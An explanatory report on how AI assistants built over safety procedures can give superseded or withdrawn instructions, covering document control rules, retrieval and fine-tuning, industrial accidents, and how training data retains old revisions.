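# Keeping specialist AI assistants consistent with superseded and revised safety procedures

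## Revised procedures and the assistants that answer from them

A safety procedure is an approved set of written instructions for a task that can injure people or wreck equipment if done wrongly, such as entering a storage tank, isolating a high-voltage circuit or giving a dangerous drug. Plants, hospitals, airlines and drug makers treat their procedures as controlled documents, managing how each one is approved, distributed and changed so that staff work only from the approved version. Some of these organisations now offer staff an AI assistant, a language model set up to answer questions from internal documents. A technician can ask which gas tests a tank needs and get an answer in seconds without opening the procedure. But an assistant can keep giving an instruction after the organisation has replaced or cancelled it.

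### How a procedure changes

In a full revision, the organisation issues a new numbered version of the whole document. The new version supersedes (replaces) the old one on its effective date, when staff must start following it. That date can be weeks after approval, because staff may need training or new equipment first. Until then, both versions are approved, and staff should still follow the older one.

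A partial change may amend a single step or add a requirement for one machine. The main procedure stays in force, so a worker needs both texts to know what to do. A partial change that applies only until a set date is a temporary change. The day after it expires, the requirements are different even though nobody has issued anything new.

Withdrawing a procedure cancels it, whether or not another replaces it. Withdrawal without replacement is hard for any search tool to handle because there is no new text to find, only a short notice and, stored somewhere else, the complete, readable instructions that nobody should use any more.

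In this invented example, a chemical site's tank-entry procedure, P-12 Revision 4, requires one gas reading at the hatch. Revision 5, effective 1 March, requires readings at three depths and continuous monitoring. A temporary change adds ventilation for Tank 3 until 30 June. A brief notice withdraws another procedure, P-09, on 1 March without a replacement.

| Date | Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
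| 15 February | What does P-12 require for Tank 1? | One gas reading at the hatch |
| 15 April | What does P-12 require for Tank 1? | Readings at three depths and continuous monitoring |
| 15 April | What does P-12 require for Tank 3? | Readings at three depths, continuous monitoring and ventilation |
| 15 July | What does P-12 require for Tank 3? | Readings at three depths and continuous monitoring |
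| 15 April | What are the steps in P-09? | None: P-09 is no longer in force and has no replacement |

The difference between the two revisions could kill someone. Hydrogen sulphide, for instance, is heavier than air and can collect at the bottom of a tank while the air at the hatch tests clean.

The answer "one reading at the hatch" is correct on 15 February, but on 15 April it is a stale answer, meaning one that gives a superseded or withdrawn instruction as though it were in force. A reader can't tell from the instruction's wording whether it still applies. That requires the document's status (draft, approved but not yet effective, in force, superseded or withdrawn) and its version lineage, the record of which document or revision replaced which. Both are usually outside the paragraph that describes the gas test, in a header or a separate register.

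### Where an assistant's answers come from

An assistant can draw on what its model learned in training and on documents that it receives along with the question.

A language model is a very large network of connected processing units. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they store what the model has learned. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process billions or trillions of examples, so no plant will repeat it when a gas test changes.

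A plant can afford fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen material, such as the company's own procedures. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes one of the cheaper forms, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added sets of numbers, reducing the number of values to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

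If the site fine-tunes a model on P-12 Revision 4, the model may describe the hatch reading without access to any document. However, the weights contain no "P-12" entry that an engineer could correct and no field for an effective date. Even a model that was not trained on P-12 can produce a plausible gas test, because its pre-training data will have included many public guides to tank entry, old and new.

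The other route, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the weights as they are and supplies text at the time of the question. In a typical system it works like this:

1. Software splits the stored documents into passages and computes for each passage a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together these form the search index.
2. When someone asks a question, the software computes the same kind of list for the question and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to it. This is similarity search. Some systems use keyword matching instead, or combine the two.
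3. The software puts the top few passages in front of the model, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from them, often with a reference to the source.

Companies now usually use RAG when they want answers from documents that the model's vendor never trained on. It is attractive for revised procedures because replacing the file can change the next answer. But according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, reliability then depends on the search. If the search returns the wrong passage, "the model will faithfully quote the wrong passage". For the tank crew, that passage could be a genuine page of Revision 4.

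Many assistants use both routes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both continual fine-tuning and access to external databases as ways developers keep a released model up to date without repeating pre-training. An assistant trained on Revision 4 can therefore retrieve Revision 5 when it searches, and its answer may follow either.

### Outdated procedures, lagging assistants and inventions

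Suppose that on 15 April an assistant tells a crew that one reading at the hatch is enough, and that this is dangerous advice. The crew cannot tell from the answer what went wrong. There are at least three possibilities:

- The official procedure is itself out of date. Imagine that the site's engineers knew about the gas at the bottom of the tank but never issued Revision 5. The assistant then repeated the approved text correctly, and the repair is a better procedure.
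- The assistant lags behind a correct procedure. Revision 5 is in force and the assistant gave Revision 4.
- The assistant invented the instruction, which no revision ever contained.

The problem here is an assistant whose knowledge lags behind the revised procedures. People often call this "hallucination", the general word for false statements by language models, and the label can lead them to the wrong remedy. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, distinguishes outdated answers from hallucinations. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, though the right answer at the time of writing was Paris. The paper does not count this as hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned before the world changed. In a contrasting example, a model is asked about a Hong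 Kong bookstore that does not exist and describes its unique collections. Teaching a model to decline when unsure helps with the bookstore question, but the model needs new information to answer the Olympics question correctly.

Other researchers classify outdated answers differently. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) calls reliance on obsolete guidelines a hallucination, but groups it separately from fabricated guidelines. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) also calls both hallucinations, but separates persistent falsehoods, which outdated information can cause, from random inventions that merely sound plausible. A worker who asks the same question three times has some chance of catching an invention, because the details may shift, but an outdated answer may come back the same each time, and the repetition will look like confirmation.

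*HalluLens* also defines an "intrinsic" hallucination as an answer that contradicts the text the model received. If the search supplies Revision 5 and the model still answers with the hatch reading, that is an intrinsic hallucination, and software that compares the answer with the supplied text could catch it. If the search supplies Revision 4, the same answer agrees with its source and will pass the comparison.

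Several of these errors occurred in one experimental system at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAG assistant built over 20 files (6,662 pages) about the Joseph M. Farley nuclear plant. When asked for the design pressure of the containment, the structure that encloses the reactor, the assistant answered 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) instead of the correct 54. The search had returned a generic document for that type of plant, which gave 55 in square brackets, probably as a placeholder for each plant's own number. Farley's own safety analysis report gives 54 and supersedes the generic document because it is more specific to the plant. Leaving out the generic document would have removed facts that the other files lacked.

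In another test, the search returned irrelevant text, and the model answered from its training instead, without an appropriate citation. In another, it expanded MSLB (main steam line break) into the nonexistent "Minor Stationary Leak". Every test included instructions to reply "I don't know" when unsure and not to invent anything. The model followed them once, when Mapes and colleagues asked what MSLB stood for and the search again returned nothing useful.

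These are hand-picked demonstrations with Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model from 2024, so they give no error rates and are a poor guide to current models. The documents were also licensing and design records rather than procedures, and a more specific document, not a later revision, overrode the generic text. The 55 psig answer still shows how the lagging fault can arise without a reading error, because the model accurately reported what the search gave it.

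### A current deployment: NIVA

The nuclear industry has moved quickly from such experiments to everyday use. In August 2026 the American startup Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) across the US nuclear fleet. It developed the tool with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for plant operation; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Atomic Canyon's chief executive told Axios that these groups chose the company through a competitive solicitation (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026) lists INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager, with an oversight committee that also includes several power companies.

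NIVA began with two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from industry documents, and the Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events at plants. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) lists the Knowledge Assistant's documents as guides and technical reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026), an EPRI presentation, also includes "procedures", and Axios mentions corrective procedures for equipment. A station's own procedures are the real counterparts of P-12. A separate Atomic Canyon product, the Neutron platform, connects to them inside the plant. The company announced Neutron's installation at Diablo Canyon in California in November 2024.

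The design is retrieval-augmented. The searching is done by FERMI, a family of models trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The training was meant to speed up document search and analysis, according to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*.

Industry staff piloted the assistants for six months. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that AI products were offered for nearly all 94 US reactors this year and accepted for most. The article stresses that NIVA reports to humans and stays well away from plant operations. A troubleshooting assistant in development may bring AI slightly closer to operations. NEI Magazine, a trade publication unconnected with the institute,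 expects it to lead operators step by step through equipment problems.

NEI Magazine reports that every NIVA answer is based on real records and includes inline citations that staff can check. It also asserts that field testing at Diablo Canyon proved the models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no error rate or test design. Citations are useful if they are correct, but in one of the Idaho tests the assistant gave the correct pressure and attributed it to a table that does not contain it. A correct citation lets a reader confirm that a passage exists, but checking that the document is still in force is a separate step. Neither World Nuclear News nor NEI Magazine reports how NIVA treats superseded or withdrawn documents.

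### Where the old instruction can survive

On 1 March the tank site publishes Revision 5 and the notice that withdraws P-09. The old instructions can remain available to the crew in four places.

The model's weights can also retain the old procedures if the site fine-tuned the model on them. Publishing a document doesn't change the weights, so someone has to retrain the model or try knowledge editing (changing the weights so that the model gives a new answer on one fact while the rest stays the same) or unlearning (changing the model so that it no longer produces particular knowledge). P-09 is the harder case because there is no new instruction to train in its place.

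Superseded text can also remain in the search index, which keeps copies of passages until someone rebuilds the index or removes them, regardless of changes in the official document system. Training slides, old permits and emails may quote Revision 4 too, and each has its own entry in the index with no revision number.

Many assistants also send the earlier part of a conversation back to the model with each new question. If a supervisor asked about Tank 1 on 27 February and continues the same conversation on 2 March, the model receives its own earlier answer, which was correct at the time.

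The last place an old procedure can remain is in an answer that somebody has copied out of the assistant. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes an assistant at the power company Southern Nuclear, where Burkett is a communications manager. The assistant gives staff safety procedures and guidance from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. Planners can use it to put safety information into work packages, the sets of instructions that technicians take to a job. If a planner at the tank site did the same on 20 February for a job on 5 March, the single hatch reading is now in the package. Retraining the model, rebuilding the index and deleting the conversation would not remove it. Somebody has to know that the package exists, find it and correct it before the crew opens the hatch.

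## How regulated industries keep old procedures out of use

Regulated industries were tracking down stray copies of old instructions long before they gave staff AI assistants. A fitter could keep a photocopied procedure in a locker for ten years and follow it in good faith after it had been replaced. Companies built document control to prevent this. Much of the information an assistant would need about a document, such as whether it is in force, exists only because somebody recorded it for document control.

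### One change, from request to audit

Two American texts cover most stages of a change. DOE's *Configuration Management* (2016) is a US Department of Energy standard written mainly for the department's nuclear sites. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The federal process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to workplaces that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities. It appears as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Under these texts, the invented tank site's move from P-12 Revision 4 to Revision 5 might go as follows.

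A technician lowers a gas detector to the bottom of Tank 1 and it sounds an alarm, although the reading at the hatch had shown no danger. She files a change request. DOE recommends that a request have a unique identifier and give the requester's name, the reason for the change, the alternatives considered and the deadline for a decision. Without a request, a supervisor might tell his own shift to take three readings while the other shifts continue to take one.

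The site then works out what else the change affects. The process safety rule requires the employer to consider five things before making a change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the modifications it requires to operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. DOE wants reviewers from every discipline the change might affect, because a change that looks trivial to one group can matter to another. It gives the example of temporarily removing a door for maintenance, which may weaken fire protection or security. For P-12, the reviewers would find that readings at three depths need a longer sampling hose, and that the entry permit has only one box for a gas reading. If the site revises P-12 but not the permit, crews will keep recording only one reading.

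DOE requires a "complete and thorough review" to identify every document a change affects, and warns that people sometimes overlook procedures and training lesson plans. DOE's own standard contains a similar oversight. Its chapter on change control refers readers to Appendix G for an example change request and Appendix H for an example change package, but the table of contents lists them as Appendices I and J.

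The next step is approval. For nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets out 18 quality assurance criteria (eCFR, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*). Criterion VI, on document control, requires authorised personnel to review documents and changes for adequacy and approve them for release. The organisations that approved the original must also approve any change, unless the company designates another. At the tank site, this would stop a planner from deleting a gas reading to save twenty minutes, because the change would go back to the people who know why the reading is there.

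Suppose a site approves Revision 5 on 10 February, to take effect on 1 March. One reason for such a gap is the process safety rule, which requires that employees and contractors whose tasks will change be told about the change and trained in it before the affected part of the process starts up. The gap is awkward for software because DOE's standard requires sites to use only "the most recently approved versions of documents". On 15 February that means Revision 5, although crews should still be following Revision 4. The standard's examples of document status are approved, draft, cancelled and superseded. They don't include "approved but not yet effective", though the record should also hold information about pending changes.

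In this case, the only problem with switching early would be that the crew needed monitors that haven't arrived. Other revisions relax a requirement because new equipment makes it unnecessary. If a crew follows one of those before the equipment is in place, it loses the old protection without having the new one.

On 1 March the site distributes Revision 5. Criterion VI requires that documents reach the place where people do the work and that people use them there, so a file on a head-office server would not be enough. DOE also recommends that anyone who asks for a controlled document be told about any approved changes not yet written into it, such as the temporary change for Tank 3. The standard also advises sites to limit how many changes are outstanding, because a reader who has to combine a procedure with nine separate notices will probably miss one.

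A document controller must now remove the paper copies of Revision 4 from the control room and the hut by the tanks, replace them with Revision 5 and mark the archived original "superseded". P-09 needs more care because it has no replacement. An empty slot in the binder could mean either that the site withdrew the procedure or that somebody borrowed it, and the crew can find out which only from a notice or the register.

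Training reaches staff who no longer read the written procedure. A technician who has entered tanks for fifteen years may work from memory, so collecting every paper copy of Revision 4 will not change what he does. For staff who operate a process, the rule requires refresher training at least every three years and a training record that includes the employee's identity, the date and how the employer verified that the employee understood the training.

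The register has to change too. DOE recommends that the entry for each controlled document list its number, owner, revision, status, pending changes and any other information needed to track it, such as its location. A planner needs this entry to discover on 5 March that the page in her hand is out of date, because the page itself will look just as it did in February.

Finally, auditors check whether these steps were followed. Appendix B requires audits by trained people who have no direct responsibility for the area they audit, and management must review the results. DOE describes "walkdowns", in which staff go through the plant with its documents and mark every place where the two differ. For example, an auditor at Tank 1 might find a copy of Revision 4 still taped inside a cabinet door.

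The process safety rule also requires employers to certify every year that operating procedures are "current and accurate". But it lists confined space entry separately, in the next paragraph, among "safe work practices". Read literally, the rule might not require annual certification of a tank-entry procedure such as P-12, although the employer must still update the procedure when a change affects it.

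### How much the rules require for old copies

Most of these rules are more explicit about giving workers the new text than about removing the old one. Criterion VI does not mention old copies. A separate NRC list of quality assurance provisions includes "provisions to prevent the inadvertent use of obsolete" documents. The process safety rule requires accessible, updated procedures but leaves the removal of old ones to the employer.

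American aviation rules make the person doing the work responsible for using current procedures. Under 14 CFR 43.13, a mechanic must use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or continued-airworthiness instructions, or others acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration. Under 14 CFR 145.109, a repair station must keep its manuals, service bulletins and similar data current and accessible during the relevant work. A mechanic who follows a superseded manual therefore hasn't met the ordinary requirement, even if nobody told her about the revision.

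For drug manufacturers, 21 CFR 211.100 requires the quality control unit to review and approve written production procedures and any changes to them. Staff must follow the procedures and must record and justify any deviation.

| Text | Main requirement for the current version | Treatment of old copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear: Appendix B, Criterion VI | Authorised people approve documents and changes, which staff then use where the work happens | Not in the criterion; an NRC list adds measures against accidental use |
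| Chemicals: 29 CFR 1910.119 | Employers update procedures after changes and train affected staff before start-up | No explicit step for removal |
| Aviation: 14 CFR 43.13 and 145.109 | Mechanics use current manuals, which repair stations keep accessible | No explicit step for removal |
| Drugs: 21 CFR 211.100 | The quality unit approves procedures and changes | No explicit step for removal |
| Devices: ISO 13485:2016, through 21 CFR 820 | Staff have the relevant versions at the point of use | Prevent unintended use, label old documents and keep at least one copy for a set period |
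| General quality management: ISO 9001:2015 | The organisation controls access, use and version changes | Covered by general control of retention and disposition |

The device row reflects a US regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026. Until then, part 820 of the federal regulations had its own clause on obsolete documents, which required manufacturers to remove them promptly from every point of use or otherwise prevent their unintended use. NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026) explains that the new regulation relies on ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers, plus a few provisions of its own, instead of spelling out its requirements directly as the old one did. According to *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of answers from the Food and Drug Administration, the old and new requirements are substantially similar.

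FDA inspectors can now examine internal audit reports that the old regulation let companies withhold. They may therefore learn when a manufacturer's own auditor has found a superseded work instruction on the production line.

The FDA also says in its answers that if the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revises ISO 13485, the new edition will not automatically become American law. The agency will evaluate it and, if appropriate, amend the regulation through rulemaking. The newest edition could therefore differ from the legally binding one for a time, and software that chooses "the latest version" could select the wrong document. The FDA page is itself slightly out of date. According to its opening, the agency stopped using its old inspection technique on 2 February, but an answer further down still puts the withdrawal in the future.

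ISO 9001 is a general quality management standard that companies in many industries adopt. Its 2008 edition explicitly required organisations to prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents and to identify any that they kept. The 2015 edition replaced that sentence with broader wording. According to ISO 9001 Expert, clause 7.5.3 of the 2015 edition requires organisations to control several aspects of their documents, including distribution, access, use, version changes, retention and disposition. The site adds that putting files on SharePoint or Google Drive does not amount to document control. A shared folder can contain Revisions 3, 4 and 5 of P-12, all equally easy to open.

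ISO scheduled a new edition of ISO 9001 for 16 September 2026, the date in the title of NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026* (2026). The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 9001:2026* describes mainly editorial improvements and clarifications. In *What's Changing in ISO 9001:2026* (2026), written before publication, Omnex expected the new edition to distinguish more clearly between procedures, which an organisation makes available for use, and records, which it makes available as evidence. On 1 March, Revision 4 stops being an instruction and becomes evidence of what the instruction used to be, although its text stays the same.

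The nuclear row may soon need a second entry. On 1 July, NRC (2026) proposed letting licensees choose a different, internationally aligned quality assurance framework. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* identifies this as Appendix T, a voluntary alternative for applicants who meet certain conditions. Appendix B would stay in place for everyone else. The NRC's chairman aimed to have the commission review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Appendix T was evidently still a proposal in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulation finalised under the same executive order.

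### Keeping the documents and the plant in agreement

The latest approved revision of a procedure can still be wrong if the equipment has changed since it was approved. Configuration management is the wider practice of keeping the design requirements, the physical plant and the documents in agreement as they change. Engineers usually divide it into four functions.

- Identification: deciding which equipment and documents to control, and giving each an identifier and an approved starting point.
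- Change control: reviewing and approving each change before anyone makes it.
- Status accounting: recording which version of everything is approved, which changes are pending and how far each has got.
- Audit: comparing the records with the actual plant and documents.

DOE divides the same work into five elements: design control, work control, change control, document control and assessments. Design control and the list of controlled documents cover identification, status accounting is done mostly with databases, and the assessments are the audits. Work control covers the jobs in which staff carry out a change.

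The databases store revision numbers, and DOE recommends that they also link equipment records to the associated documents. At the tank site, the record for the gas monitors would point to P-12, the permit form and the training course. If an engineer later proposes a monitor with a different alarm setting, she can see from the links that she needs to check all three, without having to remember that they exist.

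Some replacements can skip the review. If a site replaces a failed part with another of the same make and model, DOE treats this as an equivalent change, provided the part still meets the design requirements. DOE cautions that suppliers sometimes alter a component's materials, design or built-in software without changing the model number, so two monitors with the same model number may behave differently.

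When a document doesn't match the plant, either could be wrong. Suppose an auditor finds that P-12 calls for a reading at eight metres but the hose reaches only six. The site may have bought the wrong hose, or someone may have copied the depth from a taller tank. DOE recommends a technical review to decide whether the equipment or the document needs to change.

Sites also can't control every document. DOE advises them to keep the number of controlled documents down, because controlling them properly takes resources, and to review the list periodically to see if it can be shortened. That is sensible for a document office, but it leaves much of a site's writing without an owner or a status, usually including the slides, emails and old permits that may quote Revision 4. If the site loads its shared drives into an assistant, it brings in a large amount of text whose status nobody has ever recorded.

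### Why the old revisions stay in the archive

It would be simpler for everyone, including the builders of assistants, if companies destroyed superseded procedures. They have good reasons not to.

The plainest reason to keep old procedures is that people may need to know later what the instruction was. If a worker collapsed in Tank 1 on 27 February, the investigators would have to read Revision 4, since judging the crew by Revision 5 would be unfair and would hide the real fault. Appendix B requires nuclear companies to keep enough records to show evidence of activities that affect quality, and these records must be identifiable and retrievable. FDA inspectors may also ask for records that a device maker created before the new regulation took effect.

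Products can also outlast the procedures used to make them. A pacemaker built under Revision 7 of a work instruction may still be in a patient when the factory reaches Revision 15, and if the device fails, the manufacturer has to know how its staff assembled it. ISO 13485 therefore requires manufacturers to keep at least one copy of obsolete documents for at least the lifetime of the device.

If Revision 5 turns out to be a mistake, staff will also want to recover the wording of Revision 4 and the reasons for it. They can then issue that wording as Revision 6 after a fresh review. Putting Revision 4 back in the binder would be quicker, but the register would then show a superseded document in use.

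A superseded document can still be binding. DOE's catalogue lists DOE's *Configuration Management* (2003) as "Archive", with the comment "Superseded by DOE-STD-1073-2016". When the 2016 edition came out, however, two departmental orders still invoked the 2003 version. Contractors working under those orders had to meet the version the orders named or ask permission to use the newer one. The edition in force for them depended on their contract, so the catalogue's status would have misled them.

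Regulated industries keep old revisions but mark them clearly and store them away from people doing the work. This separation depends on where the documents are stored and who can open them. Giving an assistant access to both the current library and the archive removes that separation, unless someone rebuilds it in the assistant's search.

### Three investigated failures

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 final report, the US Chemical Safety Board identified many causes, including faulty instruments, poor supervision, and outdated and ineffective start-up procedures. The procedures did not address recurring start-up problems, and operators had come to believe they could alter or skip steps. In earlier start-ups, crews had often run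 the tower fuller than the procedure specified, because losing the liquid level could damage a furnace downstream.

The crew's difficulty at Texas City was with the official text itself, so removing every old copy would not have helped, and neither would a fully updated assistant. The requirement to certify procedures as current every year had been in force since the 1990s. The value of that certification depends on what the procedures are compared with, and at Texas City the useful comparison was with what operators actually did.

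A radiotherapy accident in Glasgow shows one way an approved procedure becomes outdated. In 2005 the Beatson Oncology Centre upgraded its treatment planning software, but for one complex treatment, staff still copied figures by hand from the plan to a form. The planner normally worked out machine settings for a standard dose of one gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), and a colleague multiplied them by the dose the doctor had prescribed for each session. In early 2006 a planner used settings that the software had already calculated for the full session dose. A colleague multiplied them as usual, so the prescribed dose was factored in twice. After 19 sessions the patient, a teenage girl, had received a total dose 58 per cent above the prescription.

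The official investigation, which the Scottish Executive published in 2006, found that the department had not updated its written procedures to match the upgraded system. In configuration management terms, a controlled item had changed without an update to the document that depended on it. The time to catch this was during the impact review of the software upgrade, months before the patient arrived.

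Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill while approaching Guam in August 1997, killing 228 people. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew was using an approach chart that a later edition had replaced. The old chart was still in the cockpit even though charts of this kind are controlled documents, with an edition date and a list of subscribers.

The board found that the probable cause of the Guam crash was the captain's poorly briefed and executed approach and the failure of the other two crew members to monitor it. The finding did not mention the old chart, so it would be wrong to blame the crash on it. Guam is evidence that superseded copies reach the people doing the work even in an industry with strict controls, but only weak evidence of how much harm they do. The chart problem also differs in kind from the failures at Texas City and Glasgow,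 because better distribution and removal could have fixed it, while the other two organisations needed to write a better procedure.

### Copies that nobody can collect

Removal and marking both assume that an old instruction is in a particular place where somebody can get it. This is so ordinary that the rules hardly state it. The controller has a distribution list, and the auditor can open the cabinet. The fitter's photocopy is on no list, but anyone who finds it can see "Revision 4" printed at the top.

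Staff can remember an old procedure even after every written copy has been destroyed. In 2005 England's National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to stop using the "whoosh test", in which a nurse blew air down a feeding tube and listened with a stethoscope to judge whether the tube had reached the stomach. The test was unreliable, and feeding a patient through a tube that has gone into the lung can kill. The agency repeated the instruction in another alert on misplaced feeding tubes in 2011. A hospital may still employ nurses who learned the test as students. Document control therefore includes training, and the process safety rule requires employers to verify that staff have understood it. Nurses who remember the method can at least be told that it has been withdrawn, and can remember that too.

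If the tank site fine-tunes a model on Revision 4, it creates a copy that is even harder to withdraw. Nobody can remove P-12 from the weights or mark it "superseded" there, because the same weights also store the model's knowledge of other procedures and of ordinary English. Deleting Revision 4 from the training files does not change the trained model.

The site can still locate the model, which is a file on a server, and take it out of service, but this also withdraws everything the model learned from every other procedure. If the site tries to change only the gas test, the change is harder to verify than the removal of a page from a binder. The controller with the binder can look at the shelf and see that Revision 4 is gone, but the site can only question the model, which may still give the old hatch reading after a hundred correct answers about Tank 1.

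## What models learn from old and revised documents

The old hatch reading can get into a model's weights without anybody making a mistake. If the tank site fine-tunes a model on its procedure archive, the training software trains the model to predict the text of Revision 4 in the same way as the text of Revision 5.

### How training stores both revisions

The software feeds in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The loss is the number that this process reduces. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, write the loss for a document as:

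−(1/|d|) × Σₖ log P(dₖ | t, d₁, …, dₖ₋₁)

Here t is the title, dₖ is the k-th token and |d| is the number of tokens in the document. The loss is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that appeared. The formula has no term for a document's status or effective date, so correctly predicting a superseded sentence lowers the loss just as correctly predicting a current one does.

Suppose ten passages in the archive contain the words "Before entry, take". Eight continue with "one gas reading at the hatch", because they come from Revision 4, training slides and old permits. Two continue with the wording of Revision 5. Where the wordings diverge, a model that gives the old one a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.1, and so would usually state the current rule, has an average loss of 1.86. Training therefore moves the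 second model towards the first. *DYNAMICQA*, a 2024 study of facts that change over time, starts from the same expectation, that several competing answers will share the probability when different versions of a fact appear in the training text.

A model could do better still by using the revision number. If it predicted the old wording after "Revision 4" and the new wording after "Revision 5", its loss at that point would be close to zero. But P-12's revision number is on page one and the gas test is on page nine. Training software packs documents into fixed-length sequences, and *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in its own set-up an ordinary document can be split between two sequences. Page nine may then reach the model without page one.

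Even if both pages fit, the revision number does little to reduce the loss. If the two revisions share 1,980 of their 2,000 tokens, the number can help predict only the other 20. Some of those don't require it either, because once the word "one" has appeared, the nearby words are enough to predict "gas reading at the hatch".

Page one of Revision 4 may also be misleading, because an electronic copy saved on the day of approval still reads "approved", even though the document controller marked the archived original "superseded" and updated the register. For P-09, the archive holds pages of steps and a notice of a few lines, and a model can learn to predict both without connecting them.

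Saito and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on short biographies and Wikipedia summaries, moving the same sentence to different positions in the training documents. The models answered questions about it well when it came first, but poorly when it came in the middle or at the end. Saito and colleagues suggest that each token is learned as a continuation of everything before it, so a question worded differently may fail to elicit it. A model trained on P-12 might therefore name the latest revision correctly and still get the gas test on page nine wrong.

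Randomly replacing some input tokens during training made the later sentences easier to recall. Saito and colleagues also tried shuffling the sentences, but warned that this could destroy the context when consecutive sentences explain a procedure. The order matters in P-12, for example, because a crew that enters the tank before ventilating it may die even if it carries out every step.

Training does not necessarily favour the better instruction. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested something similar by training small models on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (individual weights) assigned 59 per cent of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct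 solution's share was 44 to 49 per cent across four model sizes. It fell below half mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter.

A superseded procedure is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because it makes sense and matches the slides and permits written from it. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the correct solution gained a small advantage over a single false rule, so consistency isn't the only factor. Small models doing algebra are also very different from an assistant answering questions about tanks.

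### Repeated copies and late copies

Wei and colleagues measured how repetition affects what a model retains. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text, into which they had inserted chosen passages between 1 and 256 times, and compared them with models trained without the insertions. The models retained more of a passage the more often it appeared, and larger models needed fewer repeats. Retention also depended on the size of the whole collection, as the same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

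On 1 March the tank site has one copy of Revision 5 and perhaps ten years of documents that repeat the old gas test. A model could learn Revision 4 more firmly from emails and slides that reword it than from extra copies of the procedure. Wei and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies and another on exact copies. At high repeat counts, the model trained on paraphrases was better at answering questions when given only a person's name.

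Retention also depends on when a passage appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished models no longer retained them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. This is a reason for a site to train on the current revision last. Doing so may not make Revision 4 fade, however, because the early passages in this experiment were followed by about 75 billion tokens of other text, and no plant has that many tokens of procedures.

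The current procedure's style won't lead models to favour it either. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal, correctly spelled text and favour features that match the majority of the data. Revision 4 is just as formal as Revision 5, and for some time after 1 March most of the site's documents will still match Revision 4.

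Even if developers remove the official archive from the training data, a model can still learn old documents from copies elsewhere. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's text various models predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models best predicted versions from around 2019, because recent web collections contained many old pages and the software that removes duplicates had missed copies with small differences. Another model, FalconRW, learned Wikipedia text from copies on other websites, although its makers had excluded Wikipedia itself.

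However, the models trained on a collection called the Pile did match the month of its Wikipedia copy, which the Pile's makers had counted three times. Giving extra weight to the current version therefore seems to work. A site with access to its model's probabilities could also use the same test to check which revision of P-12 the model predicts best.

Some developers remove older versions before training. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes software that looks for near-identical pages and keeps the one collected most recently. The same method might keep Revision 5 of P-12 and drop Revision 4, provided it compared effective dates rather than the dates the files were last copied. It would not remove P-09, because a withdrawn procedure has no newer near-duplicate.

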